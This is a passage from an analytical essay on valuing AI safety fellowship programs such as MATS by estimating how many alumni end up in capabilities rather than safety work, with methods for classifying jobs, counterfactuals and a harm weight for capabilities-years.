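| Unknown | No reliable information | Neither, but report the number |

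Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. An alum who designs more efficient training methods at a university belongs in the same category as one who works on pretraining at a frontier lab.

Capabilities work at startups that sell training environments is easy to miss because these startups don't train frontier models themselves. An environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, such as repairing a faulty program, that a model can practice on thousands of times. When a lab buys environments to make its models better at programming, the people who built them have done capabilities work for the lab. The founder's old fellowship may still list the company as an AI safety startup. An evaluator should check what the customers buy before accepting that label, because an environment that teaches a model to admit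 mistakes is different from one that teaches it to write faster code.

Mixed roles are the hardest to sort, partly because people usually define safety work by its aim and capabilities work by its effect, so one job can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly as a safety technique, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. Kidd argues that "all safety work is capabilities work". Even if that is true to some degree, testing a model for deception and making its training run faster are very different jobs, and a valuation should distinguish between them.

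Many jobs at frontier labs combine safety and capabilities work. For example, safety researchers may find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and other engineers then have to build it into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs often fill such jobs from their existing engineering staff, so an alumnus who joined as a safety researcher could later move into one without changing employer.

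If a profile gives only a job title, the evaluator can look for the person's team, recent papers or a project description. If that isn't enough, the evaluator can ask how the person divided the past month between making models safer and making them more capable or useful. This usually works better than asking whether they do "safety" or "capabilities". If the answer is 70% and 30%, the evaluator can use those figures instead of the default half-and-half split.

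Two people should sort the jobs independently, ideally without knowing which program each alum attended. If they disagree about a quarter of the lab jobs, they should report this, because the result depends heavily on who did the sorting.

### Trying the scheme on real jobs

The alumni in the 2024 MATS survey wrote short descriptions of their work. Three who had completed the program within the survey's scope, including the two who replied late, ticked the capabilities box:

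- "Pretraining team at Anthropic" is a pretraining role. Without evidence that this person works on something like removing dangerous material from the training data, it counts as capabilities work.
- "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" is a mixed role. The default split gives half a safety job and half a capabilities job.
- "AI safety-boosting startups at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator" sounds like safety work, even though the person ticked capabilities. (The name is short for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people.) What the startups sell would decide it.

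If only the first person counts, the capabilities share is 1 out of 74, or 1.4%. This matches the published figure, though MATS reached it by leaving out the late replies. Counting the second person as half raises the share to 2.0%, counting them fully raises it to 2.7%, and counting all three people raises it to 4.1%. So even with all the replies included, the choice of category can triple the result.

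Other descriptions are easier to sort. One alumnus was about to join an Anthropic team that studies "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. That is a safety team at a frontier lab. They also hoped to gain engineering experience at a lab, so their job would be worth checking again in two years. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on topics other than alignment who thought about alignment in their spare time. That job is unrelated, and the spare-time thinking adds very little to a count of full-time years. A third was co-founding a "for-profit AI safety company with a product". Despite the word "safety", that job could be in the mixed category if, for example, the product makes AI agents more reliable.

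The answers from people who ticked only "alignment/control" are also worth rechecking. MATS said that alumni on safety teams at the labs generally chose this option and that some of them also chose capabilities, so two people with nearly the same job could have given different answers. An outside evaluator might move a few of the 35 people who chose alignment or control into the mixed category. Each person moved would add about 0.7 percentage points to the capabilities share if counted as half a capabilities job.

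A hypothetical program has 100 alumni, of whom 50 do safety work outside frontier labs and 12 are on safety teams at those labs. Another 10 have mixed roles at the labs, 4 have pretraining or product roles there, and 2 work for startups that sell training environments. Fourteen have unrelated jobs or none, and the evaluator can't find the other 8.

| Rule for lab jobs | Safety jobs | Capabilities jobs | Ratio |
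|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab job is safety work | 76 | 2 | 38:1 |
| Mixed roles are safety work | 72 | 6 | 12:1 |
| Mixed roles count half and half | 67 | 11 | 6.1:1 |
| Mixed roles are capabilities work | 62 | 16 | 3.9:1 |
| Every lab job is capabilities work | 50 | 28 | 1.8:1 |

The first and last rules use only the employer's name, and their ratios differ by a factor of more than 20. Sorting people by role narrows the gap to a factor of about three, from 12:1 to 3.9:1. All of the remaining difference comes from the ten mixed roles, so it makes sense to spend most of the available time on those ten people and to publish the results under all three ways of counting them.

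The ratio also depends on what work the eight missing people did. Under the half-and-half rule, it would range from 3.5:1 if they all did capabilities work to 6.8:1 if they all did safety work.

One commenter under Bergal's post argued that research on controlling today's models may mainly speed up capabilities, unless it also works for much more powerful systems. On that view, many of the 62 clear safety jobs would count as capabilities work. Changing the labels can't resolve this disagreement about whether the work does harm. But if the evaluator keeps the categories separate, a reader who holds this view can weight each one differently.

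### Turning jobs into years

All of these counts record alumni jobs at a single point in time. The net value formula uses years of work, and the two measures can give quite different answers.

Suppose three alumni finished a program three years ago. The first has spent the three years at a safety nonprofit. The second did independent safety research for one year and then joined a pretraining team. The third worked on pretraining for two years and moved to a safety team a year ago. A snapshot today shows two people in safety work and one in capabilities work, but over the three years the group has done a combined five years of safety work and four of capabilities work.

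Future years matter even more, because most alumni are young. Kidd put the median age of MATS fellows at 27. If eight alumni stay in safety work for an average of three more years and one stays in capabilities work for six, the snapshot ratio is 8:1 but the ratio of future years is only 4:1. Nobody has published how long MATS alumni stay in each kind of work. An evaluator can estimate this by following each cohort at regular intervals, such as one, three and five years after the program.

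Much of alumni's job history is public, since people who list their jobs online usually include the dates. For each person, the evaluator can record every job since the program ended, when it began and ended, whether it was full time, and how much of it was safety work and how much was capabilities work. A full-time year in a role split evenly between the two adds half a year to each total. Someone who spends two days a week on safety research alongside an unrelated job adds 0.4 safety-years per year.

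The MATS erratum suggests deciding, before collecting any data, who counts as an alumnus and what the deadline for replies is. The list should start with everyone who entered the program and mark those who left early, because otherwise a fellow who quits halfway to join a frontier lab would be missing from the count. Replies that arrive after the deadline can go into the next update, whichever kind of job they report.

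## Estimating what alumni would have done without the program

Even a complete record of alumni jobs isn't enough to measure a program's effect on capabilities work. Some alumni on pretraining teams would have joined one anyway, so the program didn't cause their work. The program also led some people into safety who would otherwise have joined such a team, but the record lists only their safety jobs. A program with ten alumni in capabilities work may have added ten people to that work, added nobody, or reduced the total.

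### Career paths with and without the program

The evaluator has to compare the work each alumnus does with the work they would have done without the program. The table gives the change in net value, in safety-years, for one year of each combination. "Neither" covers unrelated jobs, study and unemployment.

| Without the program | With it: safety | With it: capabilities | With it: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
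| Safety | 0 | −(1 + *w*) | −1 |
| Capabilities | 1 + *w* | 0 | *w* |
| Neither | 1 | −*w* | 0 |

Moving someone from capabilities to safety adds a safety-year and removes a capabilities-year, so it is worth 1 + *w*, where *w* is the harm of a capabilities-year measured in safety-years. If *w* is 3, that is four times the value of recruiting the same person from a bank. Keeping a safety researcher in the field is also worth 1 + *w* if they were about to join a pretraining team, but only 1 if they were about to leave AI. Moving someone into capabilities is worth −*w* if they would otherwise have worked outside AI, and −(1 + *w*) if they would otherwise have done safety work, because the field also loses their research. An alumnus whose career the program didn't change counts for zero, however good or bad their work is.

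These signs assume that *w* is above zero.

Programs often change when someone starts a job but not which job they take. A fellow who joins a team a year sooner adds one safety-year if it is a safety team, or one capabilities-year if it is a pretraining team.

Since nobody can be certain what a particular person would have done, the evaluator can split each alumnus across several rows by probability. Suppose an alumna works on pretraining, and the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance she would have done so anyway, a 20% chance she would have worked at a bank and a 10% chance she would have done safety research. Each year of her work then changes the program's value by −0.2*w* − 0.1(1 + *w*), or −0.1 − 0.3*w*. Counting her as a full capabilities alumna would give −*w* instead.

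### Three programs with identical alumni

The ten-student example from the Center for AI Safety shows how much this matters. When a tenth of the research was capabilities work that the program had caused, the result fell from 52.2 QARYs per $1 million at a *w* of 0 to zero at a *w* of 9. Suppose instead that a tenth of the students' research would have been capabilities work without the program too. Then

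with the program: 10.44 − 1.16*w*

without the program: 0 − 1.16*w*

difference: 10.44 QARYs, or 52.2 per $1 million.

The harm is the same with and without the program, so it cancels and the result is 52.2 for any value of *w*. Anyone using the Center for AI Safety's model has to enter the harmful research in both scenarios, or the model will count all of the harm against the program.

The program could also have reduced capabilities work. If a fifth of the research would have been capabilities work without the program, the difference is 10.44 + 1.16*w*.

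| Share that would have been capabilities work without the program | *w* = 1 | *w* = 9 | *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0 | −63.8 |
| A tenth | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| A fifth | 58 | 104.4 | 168.2 |

In all three rows, an alumni survey would show nine tenths of alumni in safety and one tenth in capabilities. The break-even weight is inversely proportional to the share of that tenth the program caused. It is 9 if the program caused all of it, 18 if it caused half and 36 if it caused a quarter.

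### Would MATS fellows have worked in AI anyway?

In May 2023, Kidd responded on behalf of MATS to the criticism that programs like it speed up capabilities research by bringing new people into AI. Kidd believed that most MATS scholars (now called fellows) would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally chose technically strong people who were already involved in AI.

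Kidd also argued that MATS discouraged people who mainly wanted an AI career. It advertised largely through AI safety channels, asked for background knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course, and paid much less than the median scholar could earn at an industry internship. Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort produced even one to five capabilities researchers. That now looks too optimistic, because if 10% of alumni do capabilities work, as the later career data implies, a cohort of 63 produces about six. But Kidd's main argument could still be right, because those six might have done capabilities work without MATS.

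MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the program hadn't existed. In response, 24% said they would have been doing alignment research on their own, 13% doing alignment research with a mentor, 21% working at a tech company on something other than alignment, and 13% taking classes.

So up to 37% would have been doing safety research already. This supports Kidd's claim that scholars were bound for AI, but it also reduces the program's benefit, since MATS may have improved or sped up work they would have done anyway. It is less clear whether the 21% would have worked in AI. One scholar would have been a machine learning engineer, while another described "a regular software development job", which need not involve AI at all. A third would probably have looked for a research engineering job at an AI lab, but added that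 this might not have been realistic. We can't tell from the answers what jobs the students taking classes would have taken after graduating. The survey fits Kidd's claim for a good part of the cohort, but doesn't show that it holds for most.

"AI or machine learning" is also too broad a category for estimating how much capabilities work a program added. A physicist who would otherwise have built trading models at a hedge fund would have worked in machine learning anyway, but if MATS led that person to a frontier lab's pretraining team, the program still added capabilities work.

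At least one alumnus doesn't fit Kidd's description. In the 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked whether the program had had a negative effect on any outcome. One person replied that they now expected to go into technical research, probably wouldn't have done so without MATS, and were less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. They didn't say what they would have done instead or whether the research is mainly safety or capabilities, so their answer can't be assigned to a cell. It shows that MATS sometimes brings people into technical AI work, and that they may not know themselves whether to count this as a success.

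For a valuation, the most important unknown may be how many of the safety alumni would otherwise have done capabilities work. The earlier estimate was about 45 capabilities alumni and 357 safety alumni. If MATS caused 40% of the capabilities careers, it added 18 people to capabilities work. Its net effect would be zero if 18 of the safety alumni, or 5%, would have gone into capabilities without the program. If the true share is 10%, MATS has reduced the number of people in capabilities work by about 18, and if it is 2%, MATS has increased the number by about 11. The share would reach 5% if a quarter of the scholars who would otherwise have been at tech companies had done capabilities work there.

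Kidd's argument is weaker for programs that recruit more widely. An introductory course advertised to undergraduates in every subject will attract more people who would never otherwise have worked in AI, and each of them who ends up on a pretraining team reduces the program's value by the full *w*. The evaluator should make a separate estimate for each program instead of applying the MATS figure to all of them.

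### When someone else would have taken the job

The calculation so far covers only the alumni, but an alumnus who takes a job may also change what other people do. If a frontier lab hires an alumnus for its pretraining team, it might otherwise have hired its second choice. The second choice now takes a job at another lab that a third person would have had, and so on. If the number of jobs is fixed, the chain ends with someone working outside the labs, and the labs have as many researchers as before. The program has then changed only who holds the jobs, and the extra harm is limited to the difference in ability between the alumnus and the person who ended up outside the labs.

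The chain can also end with an extra job. If a lab hires everyone who passes its interviews, or had been unable to fill the position, training one more qualified person adds one more researcher.

The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. In its evaluation of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research noted that new researchers won't advance the field if it is short of funding rather than people. Arb couldn't tell which was scarcer, because a shortage of either would explain why nobody is working on many open questions. A new researcher who needs a grant from the donor who paid for their training may take someone else's place, while one paid by a government or company adds to the total without using donors' money.

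More recent evidence suggests that many people in junior safety jobs are highly replaceable. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organizations are held back by a lack of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. An organization that can supervise only two new people will hire two, whether 50 or 500 qualified people apply. A program that adds another junior applicant therefore mostly changes who gets hired, whereas producing someone who can supervise others can add several jobs.

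There is no similar evidence on the labs. They have the money to create a position for an unusually good candidate, which makes that candidate less replaceable. The people they hire for ordinary engineering jobs are more replaceable, because those jobs attract many applicants.

If a job is 75% replaceable, a year in it adds a quarter of a year to the total. How much replaceability changes the break-even weight depends on how much it differs between safety and capabilities jobs. The table uses the earlier program with eight safety alumni and one capabilities alumnus, none of whom would otherwise have worked in AI.

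| Assumption | Safety-years added | Capabilities-years added | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is replaceable | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Both kinds of job are 75% replaceable | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Safety jobs 75%, capabilities jobs 90% | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Safety jobs 75%, capabilities jobs 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The same, and one displaced safety candidate joins a lab | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If safety and capabilities hires are equally replaceable, the program's benefits and harms shrink by the same proportion, so the break-even weight stays at 8. An evaluator who discounts only the harm from capabilities work, because "the lab would have hired someone anyway", will overstate the program's value.

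The last row covers the program's effect on the six other candidates whom the eight safety alumni displaced. Those candidates still need jobs. If one of them gives up on safety and joins a frontier lab, the program has added capabilities work that an alumni survey would miss, because that person never attended the program.

A program should also get less than the full *w* of credit for drawing a researcher out of capabilities work and into a safety team if the lab quickly replaces them. The evaluator should assume the same replaceability for people entering and leaving the same kind of job.

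### Asking alumni and applicants

Most of the evidence on what programs changed comes from asking people. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal refers to many individual conversations that suggest large effects on people who now work on AI safety. Questions are easy to add to an existing survey, but the estimates vary widely with the method.

Estimates of how many people a program brought into AI safety research can vary widely, as Arb Research's work on AI Safety Camp shows. Of 24 participants who answered its survey, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from three earlier camps. Twenty-one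 of them had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had since published something unconnected to their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight of the 101, or 7.9%.

The screening made the estimate more believable, but there was still no control group, and some of the eight might have started publishing anyway. Arb Research also assumed that the camp had no negative effects. Because it counted publications on AI as well as AI safety, someone who later wrote a capabilities paper might have counted as a success.

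Asking alumni how a program helped them doesn't separate safety careers from capabilities careers either. In its 2025 survey, 32 alumni told MATS that it had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their resume and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. All of these would help someone get a job on a pretraining team. MATS warns that the answers are the alumni's own view of its effect, not a controlled estimate.

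People may also misjudge what they would have done. Someone who feels uneasy about working on capabilities has a motive to believe they would have taken the job anyway, while a grateful safety researcher may give the program too much credit. Willingness to attend without pay is indirect evidence. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way into safety work. But they answered after the program, when they already knew what it was worth to them.

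It is better to ask people when they apply, before anyone knows the outcome. The application form could ask how likely they are to be doing safety work, capabilities work or neither in two years if they don't get in. This would take applicants a few minutes, and the program could later check the answers of those it rejected. If rejected applicants gave themselves a 50% chance of working in safety and only 30% of them did, the evaluator could adjust the accepted applicants' estimates down.

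### Comparing fellows with rejected applicants

Following rejected applicants shows directly what people do without the program. The best to follow are those who narrowly missed a place, because they should be similar to the fellows who were narrowly accepted. If the two groups' careers later differ, the program is a likely cause. The 2026 audit of 17 AI safety programs found that none had published such a comparison, but two programs in neighboring fields have tried one.

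Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* covers a six-month program on effective altruism and careers that ended in April 2023. Afterwards, the organizers surveyed the 30 strongest rejected applicants who weren't already deeply involved in effective altruism, offering each a $20 gift card to respond. Of the 14 who replied, 71% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, compared with 92% of the fellows.

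Without the comparison, the organizers might have credited the program with the full 92%. The comparison puts the apparent effect at 21 percentage points, and even that is uncertain, because two more yes answers among the 14 would have cut the gap to six points. The fellows were also stronger applicants to begin with, and the measure would count someone who joined a pretraining team with good intentions as an improvement. But the gift cards cost at most $600, compared with about $230,000 for the program.

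Leaf, which runs programs for talented teenagers in the UK, made a more careful comparison. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes how Leaf followed up with accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to its 2023 residential fellowship after three months and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups. Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost, and decided to deprioritize residential programs indefinitely. Three months is too short to learn what jobs teenagers will take, so a comparison of capabilities careers would need to run for several years.

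MATS already has the application records needed for this estimate. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort, some 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the finalists and put those lower down on a waitlist. An evaluator could compare the last people to get offers with the first people on each waitlist, using public profiles to see where they work two and four years later. For 200 people, this might take one person two months. MATS would need the applicants' permission, which it could ask for on the application form.

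Comparing fellows with near-misses would work much better for safety careers than for capabilities careers, which are rarer. With 100 people in each group, an evaluator who found 80% of fellows and 60% of near-misses in safety work could be confident that the difference was not just chance, but a difference between 10% and 5% in capabilities work could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 435 people in each group, so several programs would have to combine their data.

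A near-cutoff comparison also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants, and they have no close equivalents among those it rejected. Some rejected applicants will attend another fellowship instead, so the comparison partly measures the effect of MATS relative to other fellowships rather than to no program.

Displacement can also distort the result. Suppose a fellow and a waitlisted applicant want the same safety job, and the fellow gets it. The comparison shows one more safety job among fellows, but the field has gained nothing if the waitlisted applicant would have done the job equally well. Asking the employer whom it would have hired instead would help correct for this.

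### Admitting people by lottery

Choosing participants by lottery makes the two groups similar on average at the start. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomized trials of career support for people who want to help animals, one of an advice call of about an hour and the other of a nine-week online course. Each trial invited a random half of its applicants and turned down the rest.

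| | Advice calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10%, and 42 finished |
| Staff time to set up and run | About 15 weeks | About 10 weeks |

Six months later, applicants received a second survey, which included questions on their career plans and attitudes. The invited groups did better on several measures, but people in the control groups were less likely to complete the survey, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also compared applicants' jobs on LinkedIn after 7 to 13 months, with promising results. This comparison avoids the problem of missing replies, but that is a short time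 for a career change.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, held a smaller lottery in 2012 that admitted 15 people and left 17 as controls. A year later, CFAR found no effect on income or happiness, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large one. For its next study, CFAR surveyed 135 participants before and about a year after a workshop, with no control group. Keys (2015) explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that another lottery would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them out for a year. Participants in the larger study did become happier, but Keys acknowledges that they might have improved without the workshop, or might have signed up at an unusually low point.

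The same drawback would be serious for MATS. Its mentors choose their own fellows, and 74% of mentors in the winter 2023–24 program said mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have worked on. Mentors are unlikely to accept fellows drawn at random from all applicants.

MATS could limit a lottery to close calls. When a mentor can't decide between two applicants for a place, the mentor would name both and MATS would pick one at random. This should lower the quality of the cohort only slightly, since MATS describes the applicants who narrowly miss out as "generally quite talented". If mentors provided 50 such pairs per cohort, with three cohorts a year, there would be 450 pairs after three years, just enough to detect a rise in capabilities careers from 5% to 10%. The evaluator would then have to wait a few more years to see what careers the most recent pairs went into.

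## Setting the size of the deduction

After estimating how many capabilities-years a program added, an evaluator chooses the capabilities weight, *w*. Its sign is also in dispute, but we can assume for now that capabilities work does harm. The few people who have published a figure think one capabilities-year does much less harm than one safety-year does good.

### Published exchange rates

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS estimated that one more median scholar working on safety "is worth 5-10 more median capabilities researchers". This implies a *w* of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that each additional capabilities researcher does a tenth to a fifth as much harm as an additional safety researcher does good. MATS argued that most capabilities researchers work on things with little bearing on catastrophic risk, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy problems left to solve.

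In the discussion of Bergal's post in March 2026, the commenter who appears to be Kidd now thought it would take closer to 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel one new safety researcher, though 10 "isn't crazy". That puts *w* between 0.01 and 0.1. With one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, the 2023 and 2026 figures together imply a deduction of 0.1% to 2.5%.

Both opinions come from the organization whose value they affect, and it gave no calculation for either. They also describe the median capabilities researcher. An alumnus on Anthropic's pretraining team is much closer to the frontier than one working on image generation, so the median rate could be too lenient for the alumni who matter most.

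### The neglectedness argument

The main argument for a small *w* is that safety is neglected, so one more person makes a bigger difference there than in the larger capabilities field. Another commenter under Bergal's post illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each field. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter called "much better".

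The example assumes that only the ratio matters. If both fields doubled in size, the ratio would still be 10:1, so by this argument the world would be equally safe, although advanced AI would probably arrive sooner.

We can find out what the argument implies for *w* by giving both fields logarithmic returns, which means that doubling a field has the same effect whatever its starting size. The overall value is then

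value = *a* ln *S* − *b* ln *K*,

where *S* is the number of safety researchers and *K* the number of capabilities researchers. The stakes on each side are *a*, the good done by a given percentage increase in safety research, and *b*, the harm done by the same percentage increase in capabilities research. One more safety researcher adds about *a*/*S*, and one more capabilities researcher subtracts about *b*/*K*. Dividing the harm by the good gives

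*w* = (*b*/*a*) × (*S*/*K*).

If only the ratio matters, *a* and *b* are equal, and with ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher *w* is 0.1. Other values of *w* require unequal stakes:

| Capabilities weight (*w*) | Required *b*/*a* when *S*/*K* is 1/10 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 |

To defend a *w* of 8, you would have to think that 1% more capabilities research does 80 times as much harm as 1% more safety research does good.

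Someone could reach that figure without thinking capabilities work is unusually dangerous. Suppose they think 1% more *useful* safety research would offset 1% more capabilities research, but only one safety project in 80 is useful. Their *b*/*a* is then 80. *w* measures harm in safety-years, so a low opinion of safety research raises *w* just as much as a high estimate of the harm from capabilities research.

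The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With *a* and *b* equal, *w* would be 0.32 instead of 0.1 if the value of each field grew with the square root of its size, and 1 if returns didn't diminish at all. Logarithmic returns may overstate the value of new safety researchers, because a small field that is short of supervisors can have trouble using newcomers.

Growth in the labs could explain part of the change between the 2023 and 2026 figures. The safety field grew 2.75-fold by rough counts, from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI speeds up AI research, collects estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold each year over 2023–2025. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply lab staff by 8 to 27, so *S*/*K* would fall by a factor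 of about 3 to 10. The commenter didn't give this as a reason, and capabilities research outside the labs has probably grown more slowly.

### An estimate based on lost time

A second way to estimate *w*, unlike the neglectedness argument, starts from one specific harm of capabilities work: advanced AI arrives sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

Suppose *K* researchers work on capabilities and one more joins them for a year. The workforce grows by a fraction 1/*K*, but progress speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power and because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Let *e* be the elasticity of progress to researchers, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1%. The extra person speeds up progress by a fraction *e*/*K* for one year, which puts the field *e*/*K* years ahead. If it keeps that lead,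 advanced AI arrives *e*/*K* years sooner.

During the lost time, *S* safety researchers would have been working. The cost in safety-years is therefore

*w* = *S* × *e*/*K*.

With illustrative values of 0.4 for *e*, 1,000 for *S* and 10,000 for *K*,

time lost = 0.4 / 10,000 = 0.00004 years, or about 21 minutes

*w* = 1,000 × 0.00004 = 0.04.

One capabilities-year takes 21 minutes from each of the 1,000 safety researchers, which adds up to about two weeks of one person's time. So it would take 25 capabilities-years to cancel one safety-year.

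This is the neglectedness formula with *b*/*a* equal to *e*. If *e* is at most 1, *w* can't be larger than *S*/*K*, so a *w* of 8 would require at least eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher.

The most important omission is that governments need time to write laws and companies need time to secure their systems, just as safety researchers need time for their work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time for social as well as technical safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic supports having the option to slow frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

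To include these benefits, replace *S* with *D*, the total value of a one-year delay in safety-years. The formula becomes *w* = *e* × *D*/*K*. With the same *e* and *K*:

| Value of a one-year delay (*D*), in safety-years | Capabilities weight (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (only the lost safety research) | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 25,000 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 8 |

You can choose *D* by asking whether you would prefer a one-year delay or 5,000 extra safety-years, which is five years' work by a field of 1,000 people. If you would prefer the delay, your *D* is above 5,000 and your *w* is above 0.2. At a *w* of 8, a one-year delay is worth 200 years of work by the whole field.

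The deduction also depends on timing, because the 21 minutes come off the end of the period before advanced AI, when the safety field may be larger than it is now. The number of people at technical safety organizations has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate for five more years, it would be 2.6 times as large, and *w* would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. But the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount would cut the value of work done five years from now to about a third, lowering *w* to 0.03. Someone who expects the most useful safety research to be on the last models before advanced AI would reject that discount.

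If another lab would have found the same improvement a few months later, most of the lost time would be recovered. But researchers take their knowledge to their next employer, so an improvement at one lab can speed up several. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the average tenure of OpenAI's US employees at about 16 months. The formula also ignores competitive pressure, which could increase the harm if one lab's progress leads its rivals to cut back on safety testing.

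### How many researchers there are

The value of 1,000 for *S* is close to the available estimates. A September 2025 count of safety organizations found about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It missed many academics and several Chinese groups, but included some people whose work has little to do with advanced AI.

It may also have missed many safety staff at the labs. It listed 25 people at OpenAI, whereas the columnist Parmy Olson found about 200 in a rough count in March 2026. Across four labs, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. Using the higher lab figures would add a few hundred people to *S*.

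There is no comparable count of capabilities researchers, and total staff is a poor substitute. The *AI companies* database from Epoch AI, a research organization, includes support staff in OpenAI's total but may leave them out of Google's. Labs are also hiring many people to sell products. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's.

If 30% of the 11,000 people at Olson's four labs worked in sales, removing them and the safety staff would leave about 7,300, including some lawyers and recruiters. But the whole field also includes people at other frontier developers, universities and startups that sell training environments. A *K* of 10,000 is plausible for people working near the frontier, while a broader definition might give 30,000 or more.

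With 1,000 safety researchers, *S*/*K* is about 1/7 if *K* is 7,300 and 1/30 if it is 30,000. The evaluator's definition of *K* should fit the work the alumni do. If *K* includes thousands of people whose work barely affects frontier models, an alumnus on a pretraining team probably contributes much more than the average person counted.

### Whether researchers or compute limit progress

The lost-time estimate also needs a value for *e*. One way to estimate it is to look at how a lab divides its spending between researcher time and compute. If a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on researchers produces as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training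 models, so 1% more researchers would increase research effort by about 0.33%.

Research effort mainly improves algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, while the compute used for training grows four- to fivefold. Measured in logarithms, algorithms then account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. If algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research effort, *e* is about

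0.33 × 0.42 = 0.14.

This would make *w* 0.014 instead of 0.04, which is near the bottom of the 2026 range. A higher estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, gives an *e* of about 0.2. Both figures leave out the money that better models bring in, which labs can spend on more compute.

Researchers' share of spending has probably fallen since 2024. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At an annual rate of $40 billion, pay would have to total $20 billion to be a third of the combined cost, or an average of $4 million each for 5,000 employees. Some of the compute serves customers, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but a pay share of 15% would reduce *e* to about 0.06.

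A more direct approach is to see whether labs can replace compute with researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to compute prices. The result is an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers and compute can easily replace each other and 0 if labs need them in fixed proportions.

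Their two models gave opposite answers. When they measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because a given amount of compute has become much cheaper, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models has become more expensive.

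Even with fixed proportions, *e* depends on how much compute labs have relative to their staff. It is close to 0 if labs are short of compute, because an extra researcher has to wait for it, and close to 1 if they have more compute than their staff can use.

The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years could.

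One researcher who did early work on training models from human feedback guessed in an online discussion that, because of crowding and the importance of compute, 10% more people in capabilities work would speed up progress by perhaps only 3%. This implies an *e* of about 0.3. The table gives *w* for a range of values, counting only the lost safety research.

| Elasticity (*e*) | *S*/*K* = 1/7 | *S*/*K* = 1/10 | *S*/*K* = 1/30 |
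|---|---|---|---|
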